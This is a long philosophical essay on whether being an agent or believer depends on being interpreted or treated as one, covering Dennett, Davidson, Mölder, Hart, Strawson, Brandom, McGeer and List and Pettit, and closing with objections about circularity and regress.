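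Suppose you want to send someone an exact copy of one of these pictures. You could say whether each dot is black or white, which would take 900 bits. For the nearly perfect picture, you could send a much shorter message that describes the bars and lists the few dots that don't fit. For the picture that is all noise, this would save nothing, because there would be so many exceptions to list.

Dennett borrows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, under which a series is random if no description of it is much shorter than the series itself. Dennett says a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot listing, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

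Some rough arithmetic makes this clearer. It takes ten bits to specify one position among 900, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If nine dots are wrong, we can list them in about 90 bits, and the whole message will be far shorter than 900 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing all 225 positions would take 2,250 bits, so there seems to be no pattern left. But there are better ways to encode the exceptions. If a fraction p of the dots are exceptions, the best code needs about

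900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

bits. For p = ¼ this is about 730, which leaves 170 bits for describing the bars. So the pattern is still real, even though someone who tried only the obvious code would have concluded that it wasn't. When half the dots are wrong, the formula gives 900 and there is nothing left to save.

Dennett then turns to the Game of Life, a grid of square cells devised by the mathematician John Conway. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours switched on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. Although this rule is the grid's entire physics, one could in principle arrange the cells to work as a computer that plays chess. An observer could predict what the computer will do by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks, or by working out white's best move. The second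 method is sometimes wrong, but it is far quicker. Someone who knew the rule but had never heard of chess would be in the same position as the Martians.

To count as an agent on this view, a thing needs a short description that mentions beliefs and desires and does better than the alternatives. The bar code is a real pattern with a short description, but nobody thinks it wants anything. For Searle's falling stone, the formula for the distance it falls is at least as short as a description in terms of beliefs and desires. The same is true of "comes on below 20 degrees" for the thermostat, which is why the thermostat is such a marginal case. Dennett gives no exact way to make this comparison, though researchers have since proposed mathematical versions of the intentional stance.

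Dennett also denies that a pattern in behaviour must come from a matching pattern in the brain. He made another set of pictures by scattering black dots around five positions, so that the bars had no edges. A program then repeatedly picked three dots in a vertical line and gave all three the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp bars appeared, although no instruction in this second step specified bars. Similarly, someone's behaviour might fit a neat set of beliefs and desires even if nothing in her brain corresponded to them one by one.

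For Dennett, then, it is an objective matter whether there is a chess player in the grid, but there may be no objective fact about exactly what an agent believes. He imagines that Brown and Jones each have an interpretation of a woman called Ella. The interpretations broadly agree, but both are simplifications, and each man dismisses some of what she does as noise. They may even disagree about whether she will take her own life. If Brown is right about that, Jones may still have been right just as often about other things, and there may be no way to combine their interpretations into a better one. Dennett concludes that the patterns the two men see could be equally real, with no deeper fact about which beliefs Ella really had.

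Many people will find this hard to accept, especially about their own intentions. But it doesn't make agency a matter of opinion. Brown and Jones agree that Ella is an agent, and anyone who predicted her behavior by treating her like a lectern would soon be wrong.

### Interpreting a stranger

Davidson also tied belief to interpretation, but he started from language. He wanted to know what it is for words to mean what they do. Verheggen (2018) explains in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism* that Davidson thought the best approach was to ask what it would take to understand a foreign speaker from scratch. He called this radical interpretation. The interpreter doesn't know what any of the speaker's words mean or, in any detail, what she thinks.

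Suppose a speaker utters the same unfamiliar sentence whenever it starts to rain. The sentence might mean that it is raining, or that the sun is shining if she has very strange beliefs about the weather. An interpreter could use her beliefs to work out what the sentence means, or its meaning to work out what she believes, but this interpreter knows neither.

Davidson's interpreter starts from the principle of charity. He assumes that the speaker is right about most things, and so takes her sentence to be about rain. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that Davidson later split the principle into two parts. The principle of correspondence tells the interpreter to treat the speaker's beliefs as largely true, and the principle of coherence tells him to treat her as largely rational. He has to judge both truth and rationality by his own standards.

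Davidson thought that interpreters have no choice but to be charitable. If a speaker seemed to think that rain was dry, came up out of the ground and was good to read, there would be no reason to say that her beliefs were about rain. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* describes it as essential to belief that anyone who attributes one must respect the norms of rationality.

This sounds like advice on how to find out what people believe. Davidson turned it into an account of belief by holding that a fully informed interpreter, whom philosophers call an ideal interpreter, could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker means and believes. Like Dennett, Davidson allowed that two interpretations might be equally good, but he thought this was as harmless as giving a temperature in either Fahrenheit or Celsius. Dennett thinks the comparison fails in cases like Ella's, because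 the two interpretations lead to different predictions.

In later work Davidson argued that thought needs two creatures and a world they share. Suppose a baby makes the same noise whenever a cat comes in. Each time, light reflected from the cat stimulates her retinas, which send signals to her brain. If we consider only the baby, it is hard to say why her noise is a response to the cat and not to the light or the signals. Now suppose her mother reacts to both the cat and the baby's noise. Mother and baby have different retinas and brains, but the causes of their reactions meet at the cat. Davidson called this triangulation, after the way surveyors locate something by taking bearings on it from two places.

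Ludwig, in *Triangulation Triangulated*, distinguishes this use of triangulation from another, in which Davidson tried to explain how anyone could have the concept of objective truth. When two people compare their reactions to the same thing and find a difference, they have a use for the thought that one of them is wrong. Davidson argued that only someone who communicates with another speaker could have this concept.

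Triangulation may answer the regress in which every agent needs an earlier agent to identify it as one. Two creatures can react to a cat and to each other before either has any thoughts, so perhaps they can become thinkers together.

### Creatures without language

Davidson accepted a consequence that many people find incredible, which is that animals and babies have no beliefs. His main argument runs roughly as follows:

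1. Anything that has desires, intentions or other such attitudes also has beliefs.
2. Anything that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. Only a creature with language can have the concept of belief.
4. So creatures without language have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

Davidson defended step 2 by appealing to surprise. Someone who believes he has a coin in his pocket, and then finds the pocket empty, realises that his belief was false. Davidson thought the person couldn't realise this without some idea of what a belief is. Step 3 relies on the claim that we get the contrast between true and false belief from communicating with others.

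Another argument uses a story from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, which Davidson discusses in *Rational Animals*. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but the cat swerves and climbs a maple. The dog misses this, runs on to the oak, and rears up to scratch at the trunk. It seems natural to say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak. But if the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, it is unclear whether the dog believes the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. We could ask a person which description captured what she was thinking, but nothing the dog does seems to settle it. Davidson also doubted that a dog could think of something as a tree without many other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and burn.

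A toddler who cannot yet talk climbs onto a chair and reaches for a cup. If Davidson is right, she neither wants the cup nor believes she can reach it, so on the standard conception of agency she is not acting for a reason.

Davidson went further and required actual attribution, not just the possibility of it. *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem* (Montminy, 2003) reports his claim that a creature that had spent its whole life alone could not have thoughts. On this view, nothing is interpretable unless someone has actually interpreted it. *Communication and Rational Responsiveness to the World* (Briscoe, 2007) similarly describes him as requiring communication with at least one other speaker.

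Montminy objects that Davidson's reasons show at most that a thinker must be able to triangulate, not that she must already have done so. This seems right. A woman who grew up alone on an island might be able to point out cats and trees to her first visitor within minutes. If a cat would be the common cause of their reactions once the visitor arrived, that is already true of her the day before. Interpretivists usually require only that someone could interpret her. *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* raises more basic doubts about whether triangulation settles what thoughts are about and whether the concept of objectivity requires language. Brinck suggests that triangulation is joint attention, in which two creatures attend to something together. Babies begin to do this before they can talk, so on this reading the triangulation requirement may not exclude them.

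Critics have also attacked the claim about animals directly. Schwitzgebel, in *Difficulties in Davidson's Arguments Against Belief Without Language*, criticises both of Davidson's main arguments in detail. *No Speech, Never Mind!* offers counterexamples from cognitive ethology, the study of animal minds. Step 2 looks especially vulnerable. If the dog finds no cat in the oak and starts sniffing around the other trees, it has corrected a mistake, but it is not obvious that it had to think about beliefs to do so.

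Davidson could reply that explaining the dog's behaviour by its beliefs is useful without being literally true. We can also explain a heat-seeking missile's path by saying that it wants to destroy an aeroplane, though hardly anyone thinks that it does. This shows that a useful explanation need not be true, but not that the missile has no desires because it lacks language. The dog has many more ways of finding things out than the missile does, and it pursues many more things. For Dennett that is the important difference, and he is willing to apply the intentional stance even to clams, describing them as keeping their shells shut until they are convinced that the danger has passed.

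Some readers think Davidson meant only that we could never confirm that a creature without language has beliefs. This claim is much easier to accept, but it fits badly with interpretivism. If a dog could have beliefs that no interpreter could ever establish, having beliefs would not consist in being correctly interpretable as having them.

### Canonical ascription

Bruno Mölder has developed a version of interpretivism that is less demanding than Davidson's. According to his ascription theory, people have exactly those mental states that are canonically ascribable to them. An ascription is canonical if it coherently combines the evidence from various sources and would not need revising if someone actually made it. This evidence comes from a person's behaviour, the things affecting her, her background, and the other mental states ascribable to her.

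For example, the toddler stretches towards a cup that she can see and often drinks from, and she stops once she has it. All this supports her father's remark that she wants the cup, and nothing he could learn would make him take it back. So she wants the cup, and she would have wanted it even if he had been out of the room. If he announces on a whim that she wants to be an accountant, his ascription does not give her that desire. Mölder holds that a whimsical ascription, made without regard to the evidence, constitutes nothing.

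Mölder (2018), in *Mind Re-ascribed*, doesn't require people to be rational. Dennett tells of a man in a bar who telephoned a biologist to settle a bet, asked whether rabbits were birds, and swore when told they weren't. Dennett thinks it would take quite a story to persuade us that the man really believed they were. Mölder agrees that we would need to know more, but does not assume that the full story would make the man's beliefs consistent. The evidence for ascribing a belief has to fit together, but it may show that the person is confused.

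The theory does not rely on an ideal interpreter either. Nobody has complete evidence or could calculate which ascription fits it best, so if only an ideal interpreter's ascriptions counted, the rest of us could be right only by luck. Mölder also accepts the philosopher Henry Jackman's point that no set of rules fully captures how to interpret someone, so there may be no single best interpretation for an ideal interpreter to find. Canonical ascriptions are ones that ordinary people could make, and Mölder suspects that their everyday ascriptions are usually good enough to count. Posłajko thinks that an ideal interpreter would know too much to judge as people ordinarily do, but accepts that Mölder's theory avoids this problem.

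Many people think of beliefs as inner states that cause behaviour. If there are no such states, as Mölder argues, perhaps we only talk as if people had beliefs. Slors (2015), in *Interpretivism and the Meaning of Mental State Ascriptions*, tries to avoid this conclusion by tying the meaning of belief ascriptions to what they imply about behaviour, so that ascribing a belief involves no pretence. For example, saying that John believes that Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands implies that he would say "Amsterdam" if asked, point to it on a map, and so on.

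Mölder answers that people who ascribe beliefs are not pretending. They are trying to say something true, and they succeed when their ascriptions are canonical. For Mölder, having a belief is just being correctly describable as having it. Mölder also points out a drawback of Slors's proposal. Whether John would say "Amsterdam" does not depend on interpretation, so it is unclear what interpretation contributes. A realist could accept that believing something is a matter of what one would do.

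On Mölder's own theory, interpretation does contribute something, because ordinary practice sets the standard for which ascriptions are canonical. Whether a believer needs a brain, for instance, depends on that practice. Several experiments suggest that it doesn't need one, since people readily ascribe beliefs to companies and robots, although they are more reluctant to say that either can feel pain. So no single person can make a robot a believer by calling it one, but a change in how people generally ascribe beliefs might change which things count as believers. Mölder still considers some practices better than others, and prefers whichever one allows us to make more canonical ascriptions.

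### Imitations on each version

For Dennett, an imitation is something the intentional stance seems to predict well until we look further. A visitor chatting with the radio-controlled puppet can predict it quite well by treating it as someone with opinions. But the puppet falls silent whenever the operator goes to lunch, and it talks about things that only the operator has seen. The interpretation that best predicts all this attributes the opinions to the operator. By contrast, Dennett counts the thermostat as a real agent, though a very poor example of one.

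Davidson has to count many more things as imitations. The dog scratching at the oak is one, and so is the toddler who can't yet talk, because on his view both show the outward signs of agency without having beliefs or desires. On his stronger claim, the woman who grew up alone on an island would be one too, however sensibly she built her shelter and stored her food.

On Mölder's theory, something is an imitation if people ascribe mental states to it that they would have to withdraw if they had all the evidence. A thousand visitors might think the puppet has opinions, and all of them would be wrong, since any of them would withdraw the ascription on meeting the operator. But if some ascription of beliefs to a machine fitted all the evidence and would never need revising, the machine would have those beliefs and would not be an imitation, whatever it was made of.

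## The view that agents are made by being treated as agents

Most interpretivists think that for something to be an agent, it is enough that others could attribute agency to it. Defenders of the social-practice view think that people become agents, at least of the more demanding kinds, partly because others actually address them, correct them and hold them responsible. They do not always say whether such treatment causes agency or constitutes it.

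### Hart on "he did it"

In 1949 H. L. A. Hart, a philosopher of law at Oxford, proposed that the main use of sentences like "he did it" is to ascribe responsibility, not to describe what happened. Suppose we see Smith's hand strike a woman and say "Smith hit her". Then we learn that she got in his way while he was hammering in a nail, or that a bully forced him. Hart thought we would take back or at least qualify our remark, although we still accept that his hand struck her. He concluded that the remark was more like a verdict that what we saw seemed to justify than just a description of it.

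*Geach and Ascriptivism* (Duarte d'Almeida, 2016) shows how closely Hart modelled this argument on the law of contract. A student learns that a valid contract in English law needs at least two parties, an offer, an acceptance and usually something given in exchange. But an agreement that meets all these conditions can still fail, for example because one party threatened the other, so the student also has to learn what can follow "unless" in a statement of these conditions. Hart called such concepts "defeasible" and thought action was one of them.

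The philosopher Peter Geach thought that Hart had picked misleading examples. In *Ascriptivism*, Geach (1960) points out that although people often get blamed for hitting someone, it would be absurdly solemn to talk of blame and excuses for most of what we do on purpose. He also tells a story about a man who fell out of a coconut palm and killed a bystander. When the dead man's brother demanded a life for a life, the chief told him to climb the tree and fall on the culprit. The brother declined. He may still have held the man responsible for the death, but he clearly knew the difference between falling on someone deliberately and by accident.

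Geach's best-known objection concerns sentences in which nobody is accusing anyone. Here is an argument of the kind Geach had in mind:

1. If Smith hit her, she will have a bruise.
2. Smith hit her.
3. So she will have a bruise.

The argument is valid only if "Smith hit her" means the same thing in both premises. But someone who asserts the first premise isn't ascribing anything to Smith, and may think he is innocent. So ascribing responsibility can't be what the words mean. Geach concluded that we have to explain the act of accusing Smith by what the sentence means, and not the other way round. He thought the sentence was a claim about causes.

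Hart accepted this objection and decided not to reprint the essay. In a 1988 interview he said that it contained some useful points but that its central claim was wrong. Duarte d'Almeida thinks Hart gave up too much. Geach showed that we can't infer what "he did it" means from what people do by saying it. But Hart also held that no list of necessary and sufficient conditions could define action, because action, like contract, is defeasible. He never claimed that the word "contract" has a special non-descriptive use, so neither his argument about contracts nor the parallel argument about action depended on such a use.

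However, defeasibility gives little support to the idea that ascriptions make agents. If Smith didn't see the woman, or a bully forced him, that is a fact about Smith and his situation. A realist can accept that nobody could list all such facts in advance.

Geach's objection doesn't refute the social-practice view either. Someone can sensibly say "If this banknote is money, the shop will take it" without thereby recognising the note as money, yet the note is money only because people recognise it as money. Similarly, a defender of the social-practice view can explain what makes "he did it" true without making any claim about what speakers do when they say it. *Social Anatomy of Action* (1997) develops an account of roughly this kind. It explains the difference between someone raising her arm and her arm merely going up in terms of responsibility for tasks, not intention. People can be responsible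 for tasks as trivial as posting a letter, so this account may also escape the charge of solemnity.

### Strawson and Dennett on treating someone as a person

Strawson was interested in what we feel when people treat us well or badly. If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but you will resent it only in the second case. If he says he didn't see your hand, you will probably stop resenting the injury, but you will go on treating him as someone you could resent. If he is two years old, you may pick him up, distract him or teach him to look where he is going, but it would be odd to feel wronged by him.

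Strawson called these two ways of relating to someone the participant attitude and the objective attitude. We take the participant attitude when we are open to feeling resentment, gratitude or forgiveness towards someone, and to arguing with them. We take the objective attitude when we think about how to manage, treat or train them. We can take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults too, out of curiosity or for relief from the strain of dealing with them, but Strawson thought nobody could keep this up for long.

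Parents can't fully take either attitude towards a small child. Strawson described their treatment of the child as a compromise that shifts steadily towards the participant attitude, like rehearsals that gradually turn into real performances. A father may tell off his toddler for throwing her cup without feeling at all wronged, but he will probably feel wronged if she does it at fifteen.

It isn't clear whether the father's attitude is a cause of her becoming responsible or part of it. The comparison with rehearsals suggests a cause, since rehearsing is how actors learn. Strawson also says that we take the objective attitude to some people because we see them as incapable of ordinary relationships, which sounds like a response to a fact about them. But he denied that our practice of holding people responsible needs any outside justification, and this has encouraged philosophers to think that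 being responsible just is being someone it is appropriate to hold responsible. Victoria McGeer (2014) reads Strawson as a consequentialist, for whom the effects of the practice matter to whether it is justified, and this reading fits well with the causal claim.

In *Conditions of Personhood*, Dennett openly accepts that our treating something as a person is "somehow and to some extent constitutive of its being a person". His claim is about persons, a narrower class than agents. If being treated as a person were all it took to be one, being a person would be like being chic, since people are chic simply if they can get others who consider themselves chic to consider them chic.

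Dennett thinks a person must meet five other conditions. It must be rational, be something we can ascribe mental states to, be able to reciprocate, be able to communicate in words, and be conscious in a special way that involves examining its own desires. To reciprocate, it must itself take the intentional stance towards others, so it needs beliefs and desires about their beliefs and desires.

Dennett gives the example of a dog whose owner was sitting in the only chair she was allowed to sleep in. She whimpered at him without success, then scratched at the front door. When he got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. She seems to have wanted him to believe that she wanted to go out. But she may only have learned that scratching makes him walk to the door, in which case she was treating him more like a machine than like someone with beliefs. Dennett says her behaviour would have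 been much harder to explain this way if she had done something new, such as running to the window and growling suspiciously.

These conditions make Dennett's constitutive claim weaker than it first sounds. The first few seem to require only that people could successfully take a certain attitude, which is just his interpretivism again. The intentional stance would still work on a chess computer, for example, if everyone stopped playing against it. Actually being treated as an agent matters more when he turns to communication, which requires one party to recognise what the other intends.

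### Commitments that other people keep track of

Robert Brandom, an American philosopher who worked out his account in the 1990s, gives a much larger role to how others actually treat someone. One of his examples is the old English practice of taking the king's or queen's shilling. A man who accepted a shilling from a recruiting officer thereby joined the army. Even if he thought the officer was just being generous, everyone else treated him as having enlisted, so he was committed to serving.

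Brandom thinks that speaking and acting involve commitments of this general kind. If a woman says the shop is shut, she commits herself to the claim that it isn't open, and others may ask how she knows. If she says she will post your letter, she commits herself to posting it, and you can ask her why if she walks past the postbox with the letter still in her hand. The people around her keep a kind of score of what she has committed herself to and what she is entitled to. For Brandom, an agent is someone who can undertake practical commitments and who reliably acts on the ones she acknowledges.

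This gives him a way to identify some imitations. Someone could train a parrot to squawk "that's red" whenever it sees something red, and it might be right as often as a person. But the parrot doesn't treat its squawk as a reason to say that the thing is coloured, or not to say that it is green. It can't take part in the practice of giving and asking for reasons, so it has made no claim.

Brandom's view is constitutive. Nobody could have a commitment if people had never treated one another as committed, just as nobody could score a goal if people had never played games. But scorekeepers can make mistakes. You may think the woman promised to post your letter when she only said she would be passing the postbox, and someone who heard her properly could correct you. Whether everyone could be mistaken at once depends on whether a practice of mutual attribution can support itself.

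Brandom's view has much the same drawback as Davidson's. A dog that scratches at the door to lure someone out of a chair has undertaken no commitments, so it can't be an agent in Brandom's sense, however clever the trick. His account is more plausible as a description of full-blooded agents, who can answer for what they do, than of everything that acts.

### Learning to be understood

McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, argues that attributing beliefs and desires mainly serves to regulate how people think and act. Philosophers and psychologists usually assume that we do this to explain and predict behaviour, but McGeer argues that it helps us predict people largely because it regulates them.

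McGeer compares it with learning chess. Other players correct a beginner until she can follow the rules and plan sensible moves without help. As she improves, she also gets better at seeing what her opponents are trying to do, because they follow the same rules and strategies. If an opponent moves a bishop straight up the board, she will tell him that bishops move diagonally rather than try to work out which unusual rules he must be following.

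We often treat each other's beliefs and desires in the same way. Suppose Anna tells a friend that she wants to learn Greek, and a month later she hasn't opened a book. Someone who only wanted to predict her behaviour would conclude that she never wanted to learn it. Her friend is more likely to ask why she hasn't started, and Anna may then start. What she said about herself becomes true because she changes what she does. Other people's attributions can come true in this way too. A father may tell his daughter that she wants to give her brother a turn when this is at best half true, and she may learn to behave like someone who does want to.

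McGeer thinks this explains why hypocrisy makes people so angry. If we attributed beliefs only to predict behaviour, we could work out what a hypocrite really believes and leave it at that. McGeer also observes that most people have as much trouble understanding people with autism as people with autism have understanding them. This would be puzzling if most people had a good method for detecting mental states, but not if understanding depends on having learned to follow the same norms. However, some philosophers think we understand others by imagining ourselves in their place, and they would also expect both groups to have trouble. So the difficulty doesn't show that regulation comes first.

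Tadeusz Zawidzki uses the term "mindshaping" for the ways people make one another's minds more alike. He starts from the idea that human minds could differ in indefinitely many ways, which would make it hopeless to guess what a stranger thinks. Cognition and Culture's *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?* sets out three conditions his theory must meet. Mindshaping must change people's minds and not merely their behaviour, it must not depend on mindreading (working out what others believe and want), and it must make mindreading feasible. For example, a pedestrian can guess what a driver intends to do at a red light partly because both have learned the same rule.

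The condition that mindshaping must not depend on mindreading is the hardest to meet, because you often need to know what someone thinks before you can correct it. According to the review of *Mindshaping* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Zawidzki's best arguments try to show that much of what looks like sophisticated mindreading requires only simple assumptions about how a rational creature would pursue a goal. These assumptions might be enough for a child to copy an adult opening a box, but they seem less likely to be enough for Anna's friend, who has to remember what Anna said she wanted. Peters (2018), in *The complementarity of mindshaping and mindreading*, argues that neither ability comes first and that each depends on the other, which seems more plausible for adults.

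McGeer is trying to explain how minimal agents become full-blooded ones, and doesn't claim that treatment creates agency out of nothing. A squirrel that runs up a tree to escape a dog does roughly what it ought to do, given what it wants and can see, and nobody taught it to. Human babies also have some natural tendency to behave rationally. But the squirrel complies with norms blindly, while people can think about what the norms require, argue about them and change their behaviour to fit.

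The account is largely causal but partly constitutive. McGeer says a competent agent needs some ability to follow the norms without help and a disposition to learn from other people's corrections. The disposition is part of her competence, while the corrections help cause and sustain that competence. She could have the disposition while nobody was correcting her, just as a glass can be fragile while nobody is hitting it. McGeer adds that people never outgrow their need for correction, so someone who went without it for long enough might become a less competent agent.

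### Organised groups

Organised groups are a good test of these ideas. People often set them up deliberately, so we can look at what the members have to do before anyone can sensibly treat the group as a single agent.

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that companies, universities, churches and governments can be agents in their own right. As Pauer-Studer, in *A Constitutive Account of Group Agency*, explains, they begin with three conditions that any agent has to meet:

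- It has states that represent how things are, such as beliefs.
- It has states that motivate it, such as desires or preferences.
- It can process these states and act on them.

A group could try to form its beliefs by majority vote, but this can go badly wrong. Suppose three judges have to decide whether a man is liable for breach of contract. The law says that he is liable if and only if he had a contractual obligation not to do something and he did it. The judges vote as follows:

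| | Did he have the obligation? | Did he do it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent with the law. But if the majority decides every question, the court will hold that the man had an obligation, that he broke it, and that he isn't liable for breaking it. We couldn't use these judgements to predict what the court would do next, or reason with it about them. The same thing can happen when a panel of experts votes on whether carbon emissions are above a certain level, whether emissions above that level would raise temperatures, and whether temperatures will rise.

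List and Pettit proved that this isn't just a weakness of majority voting. No way of combining individual judgements can meet all four of these conditions:

- It works for any set of views the members might have, provided each member's views are consistent and complete.
- It always produces consistent and complete judgements for the group.
- It gives every member equal weight.
- It decides each question in the same way, and only by what the members think about that question.

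List and Pettit recommend relaxing the last condition. The court could vote only on the obligation and the action and then apply the law, which would make the man liable even though two of the three judges think he isn't. It could instead vote only on liability and take no collective view of the reasons. A group can also settle its questions in a fixed order, so that earlier answers limit later ones, or talk until its members agree on which answer to give up.

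If the court votes on each reason separately and there are enough of them, it can even reach a verdict that every judge rejects. Suppose that liability requires a valid contract, an obligation and a breach, and that each of three judges denies a different one. Every condition then gets two votes out of three, so the court finds the man liable although all three judges think he isn't. *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility* treats a group's ability to believe things none of its members believe as strong evidence of an agent over and above the members. But the average of a crowd's guesses at the weight of an ox may also be a number that nobody guessed, and the average isn't an agent. The court has a better claim to being an agent because it can notice when its judgements conflict, correct them, and act on the result.

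Pauer-Studer objects that a voting procedure can't create a group agent, because an agent must already exist to consider which procedure suits its aims and values. A robot does not choose its program, but a company should be able to explain why it decides things as it does. The objection seems right about a mature company but is less of a problem for a new one, because the founders can choose the first procedure as individuals, and the company can later use that procedure to reconsider its rules.

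In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit also argues that corporations can be fit to be held responsible for what they do, because they are conversable, roughly in the sense that others can reason with them, and any conversable agent is fit to be held responsible. For List and Pettit, an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally or in some similar way, can judge the options, and has enough control to act on its judgement.

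Pettit argues that it can make sense to hold some groups responsible before they meet these conditions. Imagine some neighbours who hold noisy bonfire parties but have no committee, rules or records. The council writes to "the residents' association", demands an explanation and threatens a fine. The neighbours then elect a committee and agree on how to make decisions. A year later the association can promise to finish its parties by eleven, notice that it has broken its promise, and apologise. Pettit compares this with parents who treat their teenage children as more responsible than they are so that the children will become more responsible.

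The council's letter helped cause the neighbours to become a group agent, but receiving it didn't by itself make them one. They still had to elect a committee. Legal status is different, because registration is part of what makes a company a legal person. A shell company with no staff or meetings becomes a legal person on the day it is registered, although it doesn't yet believe, want or do anything.

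### A hermit, an enslaved person and a doll

A hermit who has lived alone for thirty years might still mend his roof before winter, even if everyone who knew him has died or forgotten him. If being an agent required other people to treat him as one now, he would have stopped being an agent at some point without any change in himself, which is very hard to believe.

Defenders of the social-practice view can say that the hermit's upbringing was enough. McGeer requires that he be able to follow the norms on his own, and he learned to do that from other people long ago. He can also treat himself as an agent. Dennett points out that people who want to change their own desires have to treat themselves much as they would treat someone else, using arguments, threats and bribes. The hermit can ask himself why he hasn't fixed the roof and feel ashamed of his answer.

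These replies don't help with someone who has been alone since infancy. Brandom would presumably say that she has no commitments, because if nobody else could correct her, whatever seemed right to her would be right. But if she eats her winter food in November, she will learn that this was a mistake when she has none left in February, without anyone correcting her. It seems better to say that she is an agent who has never had to answer to anyone.

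The case of an enslaved person is more troubling, because on this view a society that refused to recognise her as an agent would seem to have made its refusal correct. One reply is that slaveholders did treat the people they enslaved as agents, whatever they said about them, since they gave them orders, threatened them and feared that they would rebel. Slave codes in the American South used punishment to deter enslaved people from theft and from running away, which would make no sense with a tool. Dennett cites Thomas Nagel's remark that even extremely hostile behaviour can be a way of treating someone as a person. Enslaved people also recognised one another as agents.

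This is a good reply about slavery as it actually existed. It shows that people can deny someone rights and standing while still treating her as an agent. But it makes her agency depend on the slaveholder being inconsistent or on other people being around. If he had kept her alone from birth and really treated her like a plough, he might have damaged her abilities, but he could still have been wrong to think she wasn't an agent.

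A defender can avoid this result by saying that what matters is how people *ought* to treat her. That seems true, but the defender then has to explain why people ought to treat her as an agent and needn't treat a plough as one. The obvious answer is that she wants things, understands what people say to her and can act on it. If those facts settle how people ought to treat her, then she is an agent whether or not anyone treats her as one.

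Finally, imagine a doll that everyone in a village asks for advice, thanks for good harvests and blames for bad ones. If being treated as an agent were enough to make something an agent, the doll would be one. None of these philosophers has to accept that. The doll can't take any attitude to the villagers, so it fails Dennett's condition of reciprocity. For Brandom, it has undertaken no commitments, because it can't acknowledge one or act on it. McGeer can say that no amount of correction will change what the doll does, whereas a child who gets the same treatment will learn from it.

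*On the very idea of criteria for personhood* suggests another answer. We usually identify a baby as a person because she is a human animal, without first checking whether she has a person's abilities, and this identification helps us to see and interpret her as one. The doll is not a human animal, so the villagers shouldn't have identified it as a person. This explains why we treat babies and dolls differently even when neither can answer us. But it makes personhood start with a biological fact, so the villagers' treatment of the doll can do even less to make it a person.

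The other answers rule out the doll because of what it can't do. Attribution could still help make an agent, since being treated as one might be necessary without being sufficient. But the villagers may insist that the doll does answer them, through the weather and the harvest. To say that they are wrong, we need a way to tell real answers from imagined ones without relying on what the villagers think.

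## Is it circular to make attribution part of agency?

Critics often dismiss the idea that attribution helps to make agents as circular. They see the same circularity in the villagers who insist that their doll answers them, and so use some of their attributions to support the rest. This complaint covers three different objections, and one can apply to a view even if the others don't.

One objection is that defining an agent as whatever agents treat as an agent is circular, because the definition uses the word "agent". Another is that it leads to a regress, because whoever attributes agency must be an agent, so someone else must have attributed agency to her, and so on. The last is that if attributing agency to something makes it an agent, nobody can ever attribute agency mistakenly.

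Suppose a man says that a joke is funny if and only if it makes him laugh. His definition doesn't use the word "funny" to explain itself or start a regress, but it means he can never be wrong about whether a joke is funny. "Money is whatever people accept as money" also starts no regress. It does use the word "money" to explain itself, but a shopkeeper can still be wrong about a forged note.

### The word in its own explanation

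Byrne formulates interpretivism as the claim that someone believes that p if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would attribute that belief to her. The interpreter may know anything about the person that ordinary people would consider relevant, but can't start with a list of the person's beliefs, since that would make the claim trivial.

On this formulation, belief is what philosophers call a judgement-dependent concept. It applies in exactly the cases where we would apply it using our best judgement, and we can know this just by reflecting on the concept. Byrne compares this to the idea that something is morally good if and only if an impartial observer would judge it good. On that view, someone from another society who disagrees with the observer is mistaken, so goodness isn't a matter of local opinion.

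Belief appears on both sides of Byrne's formula, which is a fault only if we wanted to define belief in other terms. The formula could still lead to a substantial conclusion without defining belief in physical terms. An interpreter presumably wouldn't interpret two people differently if they and their surroundings were physically identical. If her judgements always match the facts, two people can't differ in what they believe without some physical difference between them or their surroundings.

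But Byrne denies that the formula can tell us what constitutes belief. It is a biconditional, so it can be true without either side explaining the other. A triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles, but it doesn't follow that the angles make the sides equal. Interpretivism also has a difficulty of its own, because to say that the interpreter would attribute a belief to a toddler is to say what the interpreter would believe about the toddler. So the formula takes facts about belief for granted and can't explain what all such facts consist in.

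This is a good argument against anyone who hopes to explain belief from scratch. It doesn't show that interpretation has no constitutive role, because an explanation can be useful even if it contains the word it explains. For example, your ancestors are your parents and the parents of your ancestors. You could use this to list all your ancestors, because it gives you your parents to start from. It's also true that a sibling is anyone who has a sibling, but you couldn't use that to find any siblings, because it gives you nobody to start from. An account of agency that mentions agents therefore needs a starting point.

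### Who interprets the interpreter?

Byrne finds one regress in Peacocke's story of the brainless body run by a computer on Mars. Suppose Martians are using the computer to control the body, and we deny that the body has thoughts because thinking beings control it. An interpreter would then have to find out whether the Martians think. But Venusians might be controlling the Martians, and Plutonians the Venusians, so she couldn't reach a verdict on any of them without first reaching one on the next.

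Byrne's solution is to leave out the Martians. Byrne thinks our opinion of the body's mental life should stay the same if someone shrank the computer to the size of a brain and put it inside the body. What matters is how the computer works, and the interpreter can learn that without knowing whether anybody has thoughts.

A different regress starts with the interpreter. She is imaginary, so she doesn't have to exist before the first agent does. But if she would judge that the toddler wants a cup, then by Byrne's formula a second interpreter would attribute that judgement to her, a third would attribute a judgement to the second, and so on forever.

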